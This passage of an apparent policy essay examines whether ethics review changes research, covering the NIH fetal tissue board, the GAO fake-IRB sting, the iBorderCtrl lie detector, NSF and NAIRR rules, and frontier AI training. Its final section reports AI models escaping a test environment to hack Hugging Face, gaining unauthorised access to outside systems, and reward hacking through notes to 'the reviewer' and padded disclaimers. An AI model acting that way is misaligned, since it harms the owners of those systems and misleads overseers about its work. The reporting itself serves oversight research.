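Critics thought the government had chosen the result when it chose the board's members. Winter reported in *Most Members of Federal Fetal Tissue Ethics Panel Oppose Abortion* that 10 of the 15 had a history of activism against abortion or the use of fetal tissue. Two members made the same complaint in a dissent. They added that the board's advice would defeat its own purpose, because NIH had asked researchers to compare mice made with fetal tissue against new models made without it. Without that comparison, nobody could show that the new models were good enough to replace the old ones.

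Former members later defended the board in the National Catholic Register's *Fetal-Tissue Research*, pointing to past ethical violations by researchers. The close votes suggest that the members did read the proposals. But the board turned down 13 of 14 projects and couldn't ask for improvements, so it would struggle to persuade anyone who didn't already agree with it.

The health secretary made the final decision, so strictly the board did not refuse any project. On 31 August, nearly 70 organisations, including the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, urged him to reject the board's advice. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the 13 projects. Some teams may have continued without the fetal tissue, found private money, or given up, and each outcome would have different implications for *d*.

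### Fetal tissue policy since the board

The Biden administration abolished the extra review in April 2021. According to the AAMC, it still required applicants to justify using the tissue and to submit a sample consent form. Applicants therefore still had to explain why no alternative would work, which is one part of the gate that could affect design.

Lifting the review did not bring the research back to its earlier level. NIH spent $115 million on projects using fetal tissue in 2018 and $53 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue*. Better alternatives may explain the fall, but researchers may also have avoided a material that the next president could ban again.

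On 22 January 2026 NIH stopped funding any research that uses tissue from elective abortions, and the health department told its other agencies to do the same. Tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths is still allowed. Teams with existing grants may move the money to other work within the same project, so the rule directly changes which experiments researchers do. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, reports that the Defense Department issued a similar ban in October.

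NIH (2026) argues that organoids (miniature organ-like tissues grown from cells), computer models and other new methods can take over. The ISSCR, an international society of stem cell researchers, expects the ban to hold back new treatments. If the NIH is right, the ban will do little harm, but it will also have had little effect on which methods scientists use, since they were already moving to the new ones.

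NIH may restrict funding for embryonic stem cell research next. The day after the fetal tissue ban, it stopped accepting new entries to its register of human embryonic stem cell lines. It also said it will ask the public whether newer methods could reduce or replace the use of these cells. Ropes & Gray notes that changes to stem cell policy would affect even more scientists than the fetal tissue ban.

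### Why some refused work moves and some stops

Private demand seems to matter most when public funding is refused. IVF had customers who wanted results immediately and would pay for them themselves. Stem cell research had donors who hoped for a cure for diabetes or another disease. Fetal tissue is mainly a research material that patients don't ask for, so researchers who use it have fewer private sources of money when NIH refuses to fund them.

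Private money can replace refused public funding only if demand is large enough to cover the cost of starting. A clinic could offer IVF with a few doctors and a modest laboratory, but many universities could not afford a second stem cell laboratory. Work on dangerous pathogens needs expensive containment and has few private backers, so the 2014 funding pause was probably harder to get around. High costs are not an obstacle when companies already pay them, as they do to train frontier AI models.

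Other funders and foreign laboratories can make up for a refusal only if they are ready to take over the work. American stem cell output took about six years to catch up, partly because universities first had to find donors and build laboratories. At the start, only a few groups worldwide knew how to isolate the cells and keep them alive, which limited the choice of partners abroad. A refusal will therefore delay research longer in a field where few people have the skills, at least until they train others.

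The effect also depends on what the restriction covers. All three US policies covered only federal money, so a scientist with a private donor could continue in the same building. Louisiana banned the use or destruction of embryos for any purpose, so a scientist there would have had to leave the state to continue. But the states that passed strict bans were generally not the ones with strong stem cell research. Politicians find it easiest to ban research where hardly anyone is doing it, and such bans displace little research.

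These cases probably make displacement look more common than it is. People remember IVF because it succeeded. A refused technology that nobody else developed leaves no clinics or patients, and a historian would have to search old grant files to learn that it had been proposed.

### When withholding support is the purpose

Defenders of these limits can reply that the policy hasn't failed if the work moves to other funders, because they never promised to stop the technology. Many Americans believe that destroying an embryo is a grave wrong, and a government can respect that belief by not making them pay for it, even if others do the work with their own money. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya used this kind of argument in 2026 when he said that taxpayer-funded research must reflect "the values of the American people".

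A democratic version of the argument also holds that if scientists want public money, the public is entitled to a real say in what that money funds. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* describes a 1990s meeting where committee members discussed how to influence public opinion so that embryo research could get federal money with little opposition.

The aim of keeping taxpayers from funding the work is a good answer to the charge that the limits were pointless. But a policy with only that aim can't be credited with saving embryos, because private clinics and foreign laboratories may destroy just as many.

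Governments can also refuse funding to delay a technology, which gives people time to make laws or find a better method. In 2007 teams in Japan and Wisconsin turned ordinary human cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos. Supporters of the 2001 limits saw this as proof that waiting had worked. The limits may have made the search for alternatives more attractive, but it's hard to give them most of the credit, because the Japanese team did not depend on American grants and both teams built on earlier research with embryonic cells.

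A government that refuses to fund a technology gives up its influence over how others develop it. A funder can require follow-up studies, published results and independent review, but only from people who take its money. The time gained by holding back is also useful only if somebody uses it. From 1980 to 1993, while private clinics turned IVF into an ordinary treatment, the board that was supposed to consider the ethics of each federal project did not exist.

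## When review gives approval without changing the project

Ethics reviewers approve most projects and refuse very few. Some critics think the main effect of these approvals is to legitimise the projects.

### The argument from the study of organisations

The best version of this criticism comes from two sociologists, John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who were not writing about research ethics. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them. An organisation without them looks negligent, but following them closely can get in the way of the work. Managers therefore tend to keep the procedures separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a university needs a review board to receive federal money for research on people, whether or not the board improves the experiments.

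Outsiders may then start to judge the organisation by the procedure. Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how American employers responded to civil rights laws by setting up anti-discrimination policies and complaints offices. Judges came to accept these as evidence that a company treated people fairly, often without asking whether the policies and offices worked. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes a similar pattern, in which auditors who can't easily examine an organisation's work check whether it has a system for checking that work. Federal inspectors of review boards do much the same when they check whether a board followed its rules.

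Adam Hedgecoe argued in *Reputational Risk, Academic Freedom and Research Ethics Review* (2016) that university ethics committees sometimes act to protect the university's reputation. A committee with that priority might block a harmless study of an embarrassing subject and approve a riskier one that is unlikely to attract press attention.

In AI, critics call this "ethics washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 about guidelines from his own European Commission expert group. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group dropped the term from its final text. He accused industry of promoting ethical debate to delay regulation. Elettra Bietti replied to such critics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that companies' misuse of ethics is a poor reason to dismiss ethics itself.

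Applicants want funding, reviewers want to help good colleagues, and the funder wants to know that somebody has looked at the project. Everyone can do their job conscientiously, and the project can still be approved unchanged. This could be worse than having no review. The formula *r* × *c* × (1 − *d*) gives an approval without changes a value of zero, but if the approval silences objections that would have stopped a harmful project, its real effect is negative.

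If the argument is right, we would expect reviewers to refuse few projects and mostly change documents. We would also expect the people in charge to cite the approval when someone criticises the project, and to keep the records closed, since anyone who read them could see how little the review had done.

### GAO's fictitious device

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) reported to Congress on an undercover GAO investigation, begun in January 2008, that tested whether a fraudulent company could win approval for experiments on people. The investigators invented a company, with a mailbox for an address, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. They sent three real, independent review boards a deliberately vague trial plan, with a false CV and a forged medical licence for the researcher.

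One board approved the trial unanimously after asking for only minor edits. The main one was a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, which the investigators wrote using medical information from the internet. According to the minutes, members thought the device was "probably very safe". They believed the company's false statement that the FDA had already cleared it, although they could have checked this in an online database. They never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

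The other two boards did far better. One asked for the animal results, and its manager worried that the device could cause dangerous infections. The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and its members voted unanimously to reject the trial. One member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators lacked the expertise to answer the boards' detailed questions, so they withdrew both applications. None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence.

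One board behaved as the legitimation argument predicts, approving the trial after changing only the wording of a form, while the other two did not approve it. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, and GAO had picked them because they required little initial paperwork. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad trial, a company that tried three boards would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − (2/3)³).

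The investigators found a purer case of legitimation at HHS. They registered an invented review board with the department and named it as responsible for the invented company. HHS then approved the company's "assurance", a promise to follow the rules on human subjects. Institutions must make this promise before they can receive federal money for such research. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and nobody spoke to the applicants.

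HHS officials told Kutz that the assurance process was not a meaningful protection, and that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff. They expected a later grant application to expose any fraud. But the investigators had put their assurance number on the company's website, and staff at one of the boards that rejected the trial said the number had made the company look credible.

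The invented board advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the board could have approved it without registering anywhere. In July 2009 registration became compulsory for boards that review FDA-regulated products, but the investigators had already shown that they could register a nonexistent board with just an online form.

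ProPublica identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, which said it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". The company soon announced it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. So a careless reviewer did lose its place in the market, but only after Congress's auditors had spent more than a year on an undercover operation.

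### iBorderCtrl

The GAO test can't show whether review changes a design, because no device existed. iBorderCtrl was a real project, with about €4.5 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. It ran for three years from September 2016 and aimed to speed up checks on travellers entering the EU. Its most disputed part was an automated lie detector. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions at home, in front of a webcam, and software would judge from their faces whether they were lying.

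Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) explain in *The politics of deceptive borders* that the software measured 38 features, such as blinking and reddening of the face. The developers trained and tested it on 32 people playing truthful or deceptive travellers, some of whom had packed soap powder as pretend drugs. The software recognised about 74% of deceptive cases and 76% of truthful ones.

Those figures would be poor for screening a whole population, in which few people lie. Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying. The software would catch about 74 of them and wrongly flag about 2,420 honest people, so only 3% of those it flagged would be lying. This assumes the software works as well on real travellers as on actors, which Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik doubt.

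The project had to carry out ethical and legal assessments during development and have an independent ethics adviser evaluate them. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), which decided a later lawsuit over access to the project's documents, describes three of the resulting reports. One covered profiling, the risk of stigmatising people and what to do about false results. Another, by a university in the project, covered EU and national law. The adviser's first report explained how the developers should handle these concerns in each part of the system. These requirements went well beyond consent forms, and the review could have affected the design if the developers followed the adviser.

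The project still built and tested the lie detector, though accounts of the trials conflict. In *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter for The Intercept used it before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered honestly, but the software judged 4 of her 16 answers false. A Hungarian policeman told her that the system suggested further checks, which nobody carried out. But Johansson, replying for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question* (2020), said the project had reported that only its own staff took part in the trials. She added that the project had never planned to pilot a working system.

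The project acknowledged on its website that the lie detector would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but argued that because the test was voluntary, problems with discrimination and human dignity "cannot occur". Like an IRB's review, this argument leaves out the travellers who might later face a compulsory version.

### The fight over the ethics reports

In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked to see iBorderCtrl's project documents. The EU's research agency refused to release most of them, including all the ethics reports. One of its reasons was that the project had already taken concerns about fundamental rights into account. In his own account of the case, *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, Breyer complains that the Commission defended the project by citing an independent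 ethics evaluation that it would not publish.

The Commission also said in 2019 that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions. According to Breyer, the agency's lawyers told the court that a project's methods don't have to be scientifically recognised to receive EU funding. If so, the ethics review had a weak basis, since a lie detector that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its risks.

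In December 2021, after reading the reports, the General Court ruled that the agency should have released the general discussion of the law and ethics of automated lie detection, which drew on public sources and revealed no commercial secrets. The agency had also argued that publication could damage the partners' reputations, but the judges replied that anyone could already tell that such a system raised ethical concerns. They found that the agency had ignored Breyer's request for the papers on how the project was authorised.

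However, the agency could withhold the parts that applied the ethical analysis to iBorderCtrl itself, because competitors might learn from them how the technology worked. An outsider would need those parts to find out whether the review changed anything. An engineer who could compare the adviser's recommendations with the finished system could probably tell within a few days.

The judges agreed that the public had an interest in debating whether such technology was desirable, but thought it could do so using the results the project had to publish. They also cited the compulsory ethics assessments when explaining why the project's controversial nature did not justify full disclosure. The existence of these assessments counted in the project's favour, although the public could not see what they had achieved. This is close to what Edelman found in American courts.

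The EU Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. But it corrected the lower court on this point, as the law firm DeBandt's *Breyer Case* explains. A duty to respect fundamental rights does not create a presumption that nobody has infringed them, and it can't justify withholding documents that would let people check. The correction didn't change the outcome, because the judges thought the lower court's other reasons were sufficient.

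### How well iBorderCtrl fits

iBorderCtrl passed its review, officials used the review to defend it, and the most informative records stayed closed. All of this is what the legitimation argument predicts. Whether the changes were confined to documents is unknown, for the reason just given.

The review may have had little influence on the testing. One of the ethics reports dealt with false results and stigma, so an obvious condition would have been to measure whether the software misjudged some groups more than others. Breyer says the Commissioner had to admit that the project had not evaluated this. The Manchester researchers who developed the lie detector had noted that their 32 participants included fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic people than white Europeans.

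The project's partners also had more than research in mind. They wrote in their communications plan that using the technology at borders would need a new legal basis, and they planned to approach legislators and border authorities to encourage the reforms. Patrick Breyer managed to undo the redactions in the plan, which the General Court thought open to criticism but irrelevant to the case. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he claims that the documents released since the first judgment prove everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. His claim needs caution because he is a campaigner and the losing party. If he is right, the reviewers did find the central problem, and the project carried on because it was only research.

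However, the approval gave the project little protection from criticism. Journalists and academics attacked it, Breyer sued, and the European Parliament expressed concern in October 2021. Nobody can say whether the Commission would have dropped iBorderCtrl without an ethics review to cite. The project is also famous because it went badly. Thousands of other Horizon 2020 projects passed the same review, and a project whose designers removed a bad feature after talking to their ethics adviser would not have made the news.

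### Replies to the legitimation argument

A low refusal rate could mean that review changes little, or that it deters people from submitting bad projects, so we can't use the rate to choose between the two explanations. But deterrence works only if reviewers would refuse a bad project. GAO tested this by sending one to three boards. Two refused it, so those two were capable of deterring bad projects.

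Approval can also be valuable in itself. Patients considering a trial can't judge its plan, and trials would struggle to find volunteers if nobody trusted the boards. That trust is a public good as long as approval is a reliable sign of quality. But one board's approval looks much like another's, so a careless board benefits from the trust that stricter boards have earned, and it can offer sponsors a faster service. Legitimacy is therefore a good argument for review only if someone checks the quality of the reviews.

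The most interesting reply is that a procedure adopted for show can gain force once outsiders can invoke it. Breyer could demand the iBorderCtrl ethics reports only because the EU had made the project write them, and the Court of Justice's remarks will help the next person who requests such reports. The weakness of this example is that the General Court ruled more than two years after the project had ended.

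In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Prunkl and colleagues warned that this could become a tick-box exercise and give readers a false sense of security. But the organisers also let reviewers flag ethical problems, and sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted another seven on condition that the authors revised their discussion of impacts or removed problematic datasets. Removing a dataset is more than a paperwork change because it affects what other researchers can build on.

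Reviewers can also approve work without fully endorsing it. In 2015 SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, accepted a paper by researchers who had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. The committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the ethical controversy, so the researchers could hardly cite its acceptance as proof that their methods were beyond criticism.

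### What evidence would separate the two accounts

Published decisions would be the easiest evidence to collect, and ARIA and the US health department already publish some of theirs. If reviewers give reasons, outsiders can see whether they asked about the technology or the forms, and whether they asked for more from dangerous projects than from safe ones. If review only legitimises projects, reviewers would make similar requests whatever the risk.

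Tracking changes from the first proposal to the finished system would be more informative, and the same comparison would help at Stanford. Engineers who didn't know which version came first could judge whether the differences affected how the technology worked. Researchers should start collecting drafts before anyone knows the drafts will be compared, because applicants might otherwise learn to include a bad feature in the first draft so they could give it up later.

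Finally, someone has to review projects after the grant. Dawson and colleagues know of no ethics committee that systematically considers ethical issues after giving its approval. They suggest comparing the harms and benefits that researchers predicted with those that occurred, much as doctors go back over past cases in a clinical audit. They admit that this could become another form-filling exercise, but it would be harder to fake than advance review because there would be a finished system to examine. For a lie detector, a reviewer could check how many truthful people it had wrongly classified as lying.

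## Review of AI research paid for by governments

The EU reviewed iBorderCtrl, its AI lie detector, using an ethics checklist that had no section on AI. The EU's newer checklist has one. In the United States, a publicly funded AI project still gets an ethics review mainly because of what it involves besides AI, such as patients, viruses or weapons.

Five invented US projects would probably meet these reviews:

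| Project | Reviews |
|---|---|
| A model that writes code, trained on public data | Scientific review, plus any statement of social risks that the funder requires |
| Software that infers moods, tested on volunteers | An IRB, which considers the volunteers but not later users |
| A model that designs virus genomes, with no laboratory work | The researchers' own written statement on dangerous biology |
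| The same model, with a plan to make the viruses | The statement, then a ban or independent review if the viruses could be dangerous |
| Software that selects military targets | Defence review, unless an exemption applies |

The coding model could have the widest effects of the five, since people could use it to write almost any software, including malware. But the team doesn't study people or handle pathogens, so whether anyone asks about harm depends mostly on a law that Congress passed in 2022.

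### Section 10343

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic computer science research in American universities. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act directed the agency to start considering research's risks to society. A legislator explains in *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the aim was to help scientists and engineers think about such risks themselves. *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations" in the CHIPS and Science Act*, in the same magazine, traces the idea to an alternative vision of NSF that barely came up in the debates over the agency's creation.

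A section of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to revise its proposal instructions by 9 August 2024 so that proposals would include ethical and societal considerations wherever these apply. NSF must evaluate these considerations before it makes an award. Applicants may describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable" risks, including products the research could make possible that could cause significant harm, deliberately or not. They may also explain how technical or social measures would reduce the risks, and include a plan for carrying them out.

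Unlike an IRB, an NSF reviewer could therefore object that employers might use the mood software to screen job applicants, and could ask the team to build it differently.

The wording also lets applicants and NSF do very little. Applicants can assert that no foreseeable implications are apparent. The risks affect award decisions only "as deemed necessary by the Director". NSF has to encourage researchers to update their account of the risks in their annual reports, but the section doesn't require anyone to check that they carried out their plan. A team could promise a safer design, win the grant and then build the original design, which would add to *d*, the share of changes later undone.

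"Readily foreseeable" is a difficult standard to apply to AI. Anyone can foresee that criminals will misuse language models in general, but it is much harder to say whether they will misuse a particular method for making training 10% cheaper, even though that method could end up in every large model. Section 10343 requires NSF to develop clear guidance on the term with outside advice, and the procedure's usefulness probably depends on that guidance.

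### What NSF has done about it

NSF began its consultation on 27 August 2024, 18 days after the deadline for completing the work. NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) invited answers of up to 4,000 characters per question by 15 November. The American Educational Research Association submitted its comments on 13 December (AERA, 2024), so NSF seems to have extended the deadline for comments.

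In a letter about the consultation, which its website now marks as archived, NSF said only that the answers might inform its future investments, policies and programmes. It also mentioned two programmes that already funded work on ethical and responsible research and technology. Those programmes can produce useful research, but they don't require a team applying for money to build a coding model to answer any questions.

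It is unclear whether NSF has changed its general instructions as the law requires. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a later NSF call for proposals for a centre to run public AI computing, required a section on the project's broader impacts but no separate section on risks to society. This suggests that the requirement had not become prominent, but it doesn't settle the matter because NSF's general proposal guide also applied. There seems to be no public example of a project that changed because of Section 10343.

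The people who run Stanford's Ethics and Society Review suggested in the consultation a way to do this with fairly little extra work. NSF applicants already describe how their work could benefit society, and Stanford HAI proposed that they also describe how it could cause harm. Reviewers would judge the potential harm, whether the team had a way to detect it, and whether the team was qualified to reduce it. NSF could add one or two people with relevant expertise to an existing panel, which might take less time than creating a separate process.

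This would save administrative work but lose an advantage of Stanford's own review, which covers only proposals the university already wants to fund. If NSF funded one proposal in four, its ethics reviewers would read four statements for every funded project. A panel ranking proposals might also let excellent science outweigh a serious risk without telling the team to address it. NSF could avoid both problems by sending only likely winners to ethics review before funding them.

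Reviewers would also need to ask what the software will do. Stanford HAI gives the example of a team that wants its AI to support doctors' decisions and promises that it will "augment" doctors without replacing them. A panelist might ask how the team will build that principle into the tool, because a busy doctor could still accept every recommendation. An applicant could score well on a form by stating the principle, but only an answer to the panelist's question would show whether the principle affected the design.

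### Ethics review and public computing

A funder can also control access to computing time, which an AI team needs to build its model. A provider can stop supplying computing time halfway through a project, so it suits the kind of staged approval that Britain used for SPICE.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models from government agencies and companies. *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023), by the federal NAIRR Task Force, which planned the resource, proposed an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members. The board would evaluate how researchers used the resource, advise on bias and AI risks, and handle complaints. It would meet at least twice a year.

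The board would also have helped the organisation running NAIRR to write and publish criteria for judging research proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Everyone using NAIRR would have needed training each year. The board would only have given advice, like DARPA's ethics advisers, but the criteria could have worked as a gate. They would have been better suited to screening out a biased hiring tool than a model that helps people make weapons.

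A pilot version of NAIRR started in January 2024 without such criteria. The instructions for the first call by the NAIRR Pilot limited the project description to three pages. Applicants had to state:

- their scientific goal, timetable and plans for publication;
- the computing, storage, data and software they needed;
- any help they needed, and any restrictions on their code or data, such as export controls or health privacy law;
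- their team's experience, and the citizenship of members who needed accounts.

Reviewers judged how well a project fitted the call's theme, whether it was ready and feasible, whether it needed the computing and how much, and whether the team could handle it. None of the criteria concerned harm to other people. The questions about restrictions could reveal a legal problem with the data, but they served mainly to match the project with a suitable machine.

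A later call has been open since May 2024. Reviewers decide by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a government supercomputing centre in Illinois. That is much faster than most ethics reviews, and many researchers would prefer that speed, particularly those with low-risk projects.

The best argument for leaving ethics out of the NAIRR Pilot's review is that another funder should already have dealt with it. The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot provides computing, not research money, so it expects applicants to have other funding. A second review of the same project could waste time. But the other funder may not have asked about harm either, especially if it was NSF and Section 10343 had not taken effect. Each body can then reasonably assume that the other is responsible.

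The permanent version of NAIRR doesn't seem to include the ethics board that the task force proposed. In its 2025 call for an organisation to run NAIRR, NSF listed duties such as operating a website, supporting users and setting security requirements. It kept the task force's proposed committee of users as a user forum, but included no ethics board and no ethics review of requests, although it said that it might form an advisory board for the whole programme.

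In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center won the job, with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). In its announcement, NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024 but does not mention ethics review. There is no public record of ethics reviewers changing any of these projects, as we would expect if nobody was assigned to raise ethical questions.

A review that changed 11% of those projects, the low estimate for Stanford's first year, would have changed about 90 of them. The comparison is rough because some NAIRR projects are probably too small or routine to need changing. The new centre could add a review when it writes its plan for allocating computing time, which NSF wants within a year of the award. If the centre used a short screening question and looked more closely only at the few projects that raised serious concerns, most applicants would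 wait no longer than they do now.

### AI models that design organisms

The US government's July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers develop models or use them to design new biological agents. The exception is work involving an "entity of concern", such as an institution on a government list or any organisation in a country of concern. Once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer, the ordinary rules apply.

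The policy does not prohibit a federally funded team from training a model on virus genomes and using it to design a virus that evades immunity, but building the virus would be subject to the ban or to independent review. The lack of a prohibition does not necessarily exempt the design work from review. The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, so the team has to compare its project with the policy's definitions and put its answer in writing. The policy does not explain how a team should answer if its model could help someone else make a dangerous virus.

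There are good reasons to draw the line at laboratory experiments. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and many of the same methods help researchers design drugs and vaccines. Scientists already complain that the policy's categories are too broad, and a ban on computing would cover far more work. Laboratory experiments are also easier to inspect than computer files.

The policy's weakness is that different people may build the model and the virus. A university team could publish a powerful model without working on pathogens, and someone abroad or with private money could then use it in a laboratory that the policy doesn't cover. The gate would have worked as written and had no effect on that virus. In ordinary displacement, another group has to redo the refused work, but here the publicly funded team would already have done the difficult part.

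The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as an oversight body that will review how people develop and use the technology, which overstates its power. The group may lead to a review gate later, but it isn't one now because the policy gives it no power to hold back a project. The policy also sets no date for the group's first meeting and doesn't require it to publish anything.

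In practice, the developers of a publicly funded biological model decide what it should be able to do. Some take precautions voluntarily. Evo 2's developers trained the 2025 model on DNA from all kinds of organisms but left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. A funder could make such omissions a condition of a grant, which would change how models are designed. US agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance under the policy, so they could add such conditions without waiting for Congress. But there is no public sign yet that any of them will, and the government is also trying to speed up AI research in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025.

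A review gate could also be placed between the use of an AI model and laboratory work. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. Such a law would not change the models, but it would apply no matter who had paid for them, which a condition on a federal grant cannot do.

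### Europe's AI questions

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, have to declare whether their project develops or uses AI. The European Commission's 2021 guide to the ethics self-assessment then has them consider whether the system could discriminate against people, whether it will influence or replace human decisions, and whether it could harm society or the environment, either as intended or through "plausible alternative uses". The guide also covers weapons and deceptive AI, and it tells applicants to explain how they will prevent bias and how people will know they are dealing with a machine.

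The question about alternative uses matters most here because Horizon 2020's reviewers rarely raised misuse, and asking about it directly may prompt them to do so, as it seems to at Stanford. The iBorderCtrl team would have had to answer yes to most of the questions, but that might not have changed the lie detector, which had already gone through a detailed ethics review.

When Horizon Europe began, the scientific evaluators also had to consider whether a proposed AI system would be technically robust. This may have given applicants a stronger reason to improve their designs than the ethics questions did, because a weak answer on robustness could lower their score and lose them the grant.

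The EU added questions about AI to its ethics review in the same reform that sharply cut the share of projects receiving ethics conditions. The reform was meant to concentrate on serious and complex cases, so AI projects may have kept more of their conditions than others. There seems to be no published comparison of AI systems before and after review, and no documented case of the new questions changing a system.

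Britain's public computers for AI research include Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, asks about ethics and responsible innovation in its standard grant application, so many researchers who use these machines will have answered that question when applying for another grant. As with NAIRR, there is no public evidence that anyone reviewing a request for computing time has made a team change its model.

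### What public money can still influence

Companies build the largest AI models with their own money, so a government can't change those models by reviewing grants. But it can pay for things the companies use and things outsiders use to check on them.

A public funder may have the widest reach through data, because companies can train on a public dataset without applying for a grant. If a funder has patients' identities removed from a medical dataset, that affects every model trained on that version. The NAIRR task force wanted to quarantine datasets with legal, ethical or discriminatory problems, and to keep an archive of retired ones so that researchers could study their flaws. The new centre will help set criteria for datasets. NSF gave documentation, metadata standards and use cases as examples, but left room for others. The criteria will matter less where companies can collect the same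 data themselves, and nobody can recall a dataset after thousands of people have downloaded it.

Governments can also fund safety research and ways of testing models. The first NAIRR call gave priority to projects that tested AI systems, made them easier to interpret or protected them against attack. This influenced which projects got computing time without an ethics reviewer having to ask for changes. The priority had ended by the call that opened in May 2024, in which safety, reliability, security and privacy together made up one of 13 focus areas. Some of the researchers would presumably have done the same work on other machines, since they already had funding. A better test affects a commercial model only if the company, a customer or a regulator uses it.

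Rules on publication can work against safety. The first NAIRR call required all results to be open and publishable, which lets other scientists check and build on the work. But a team that finds its model is dangerous may need to withhold some results. For pathogen research, the government's July 2026 policy includes limits on sharing information in its list of possible safeguards. NAIRR also encourages researchers to create open-source foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt. Once a team releases such a model, neither the team nor the funder can take back the copies. A review just before release could use test results from the finished model.

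Governments may have more influence over privately funded models if companies want to use public sites. In July 2026 Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Illinois, asked industry for ideas about a national AI supercomputing centre with 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that private investment would pay for most of it, with the chipmaker NVIDIA as an anchor partner. The laboratory could require safety tests from everyone who trains a large model there, including companies that receive no grant. It would have to settle this before signing contracts, because the investors will want a say in the rules. A company that dislikes the tests may still be able to rent chips elsewhere.

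## Review of frontier AI training runs

Companies pay for nearly all frontier training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas to build GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to get approval before starting such a run. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or changed some of their training in 2026, which provides a little evidence of what reviewing a run can do.

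### Where a review could act

A training run has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

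| Decision | What a reviewer could know | What is costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and buying computing | The size, cost and purpose of the run, but only forecasts of the model's abilities | Contracts for chips, buildings and power, although the chips can serve another run |
| Choosing data and training objectives | What the model will learn from and what training will reward | Very little before the run, but removing something the model has learned may mean retraining it |
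| Continuing past a checkpoint | Test results from an unfinished model | The computing spent since the last good checkpoint |
| Post-training | How the model behaves on realistic tasks | Days or weeks of training |
| Use inside the company | Most of what tests can show | Any damage the model does, and the work it has contributed to |
| Release | The same, plus the experience of staff | Copies of the model, if the company lets people download it |

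A review held only at release, the last of these decisions, can come too late, because a company's models can do harm before then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Staff may also rely on a model long before its release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software and generate training data.

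### Training that companies changed or paused

The clearest change to a model came in February 2026, during the RL training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the problem, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't relearn these habits.

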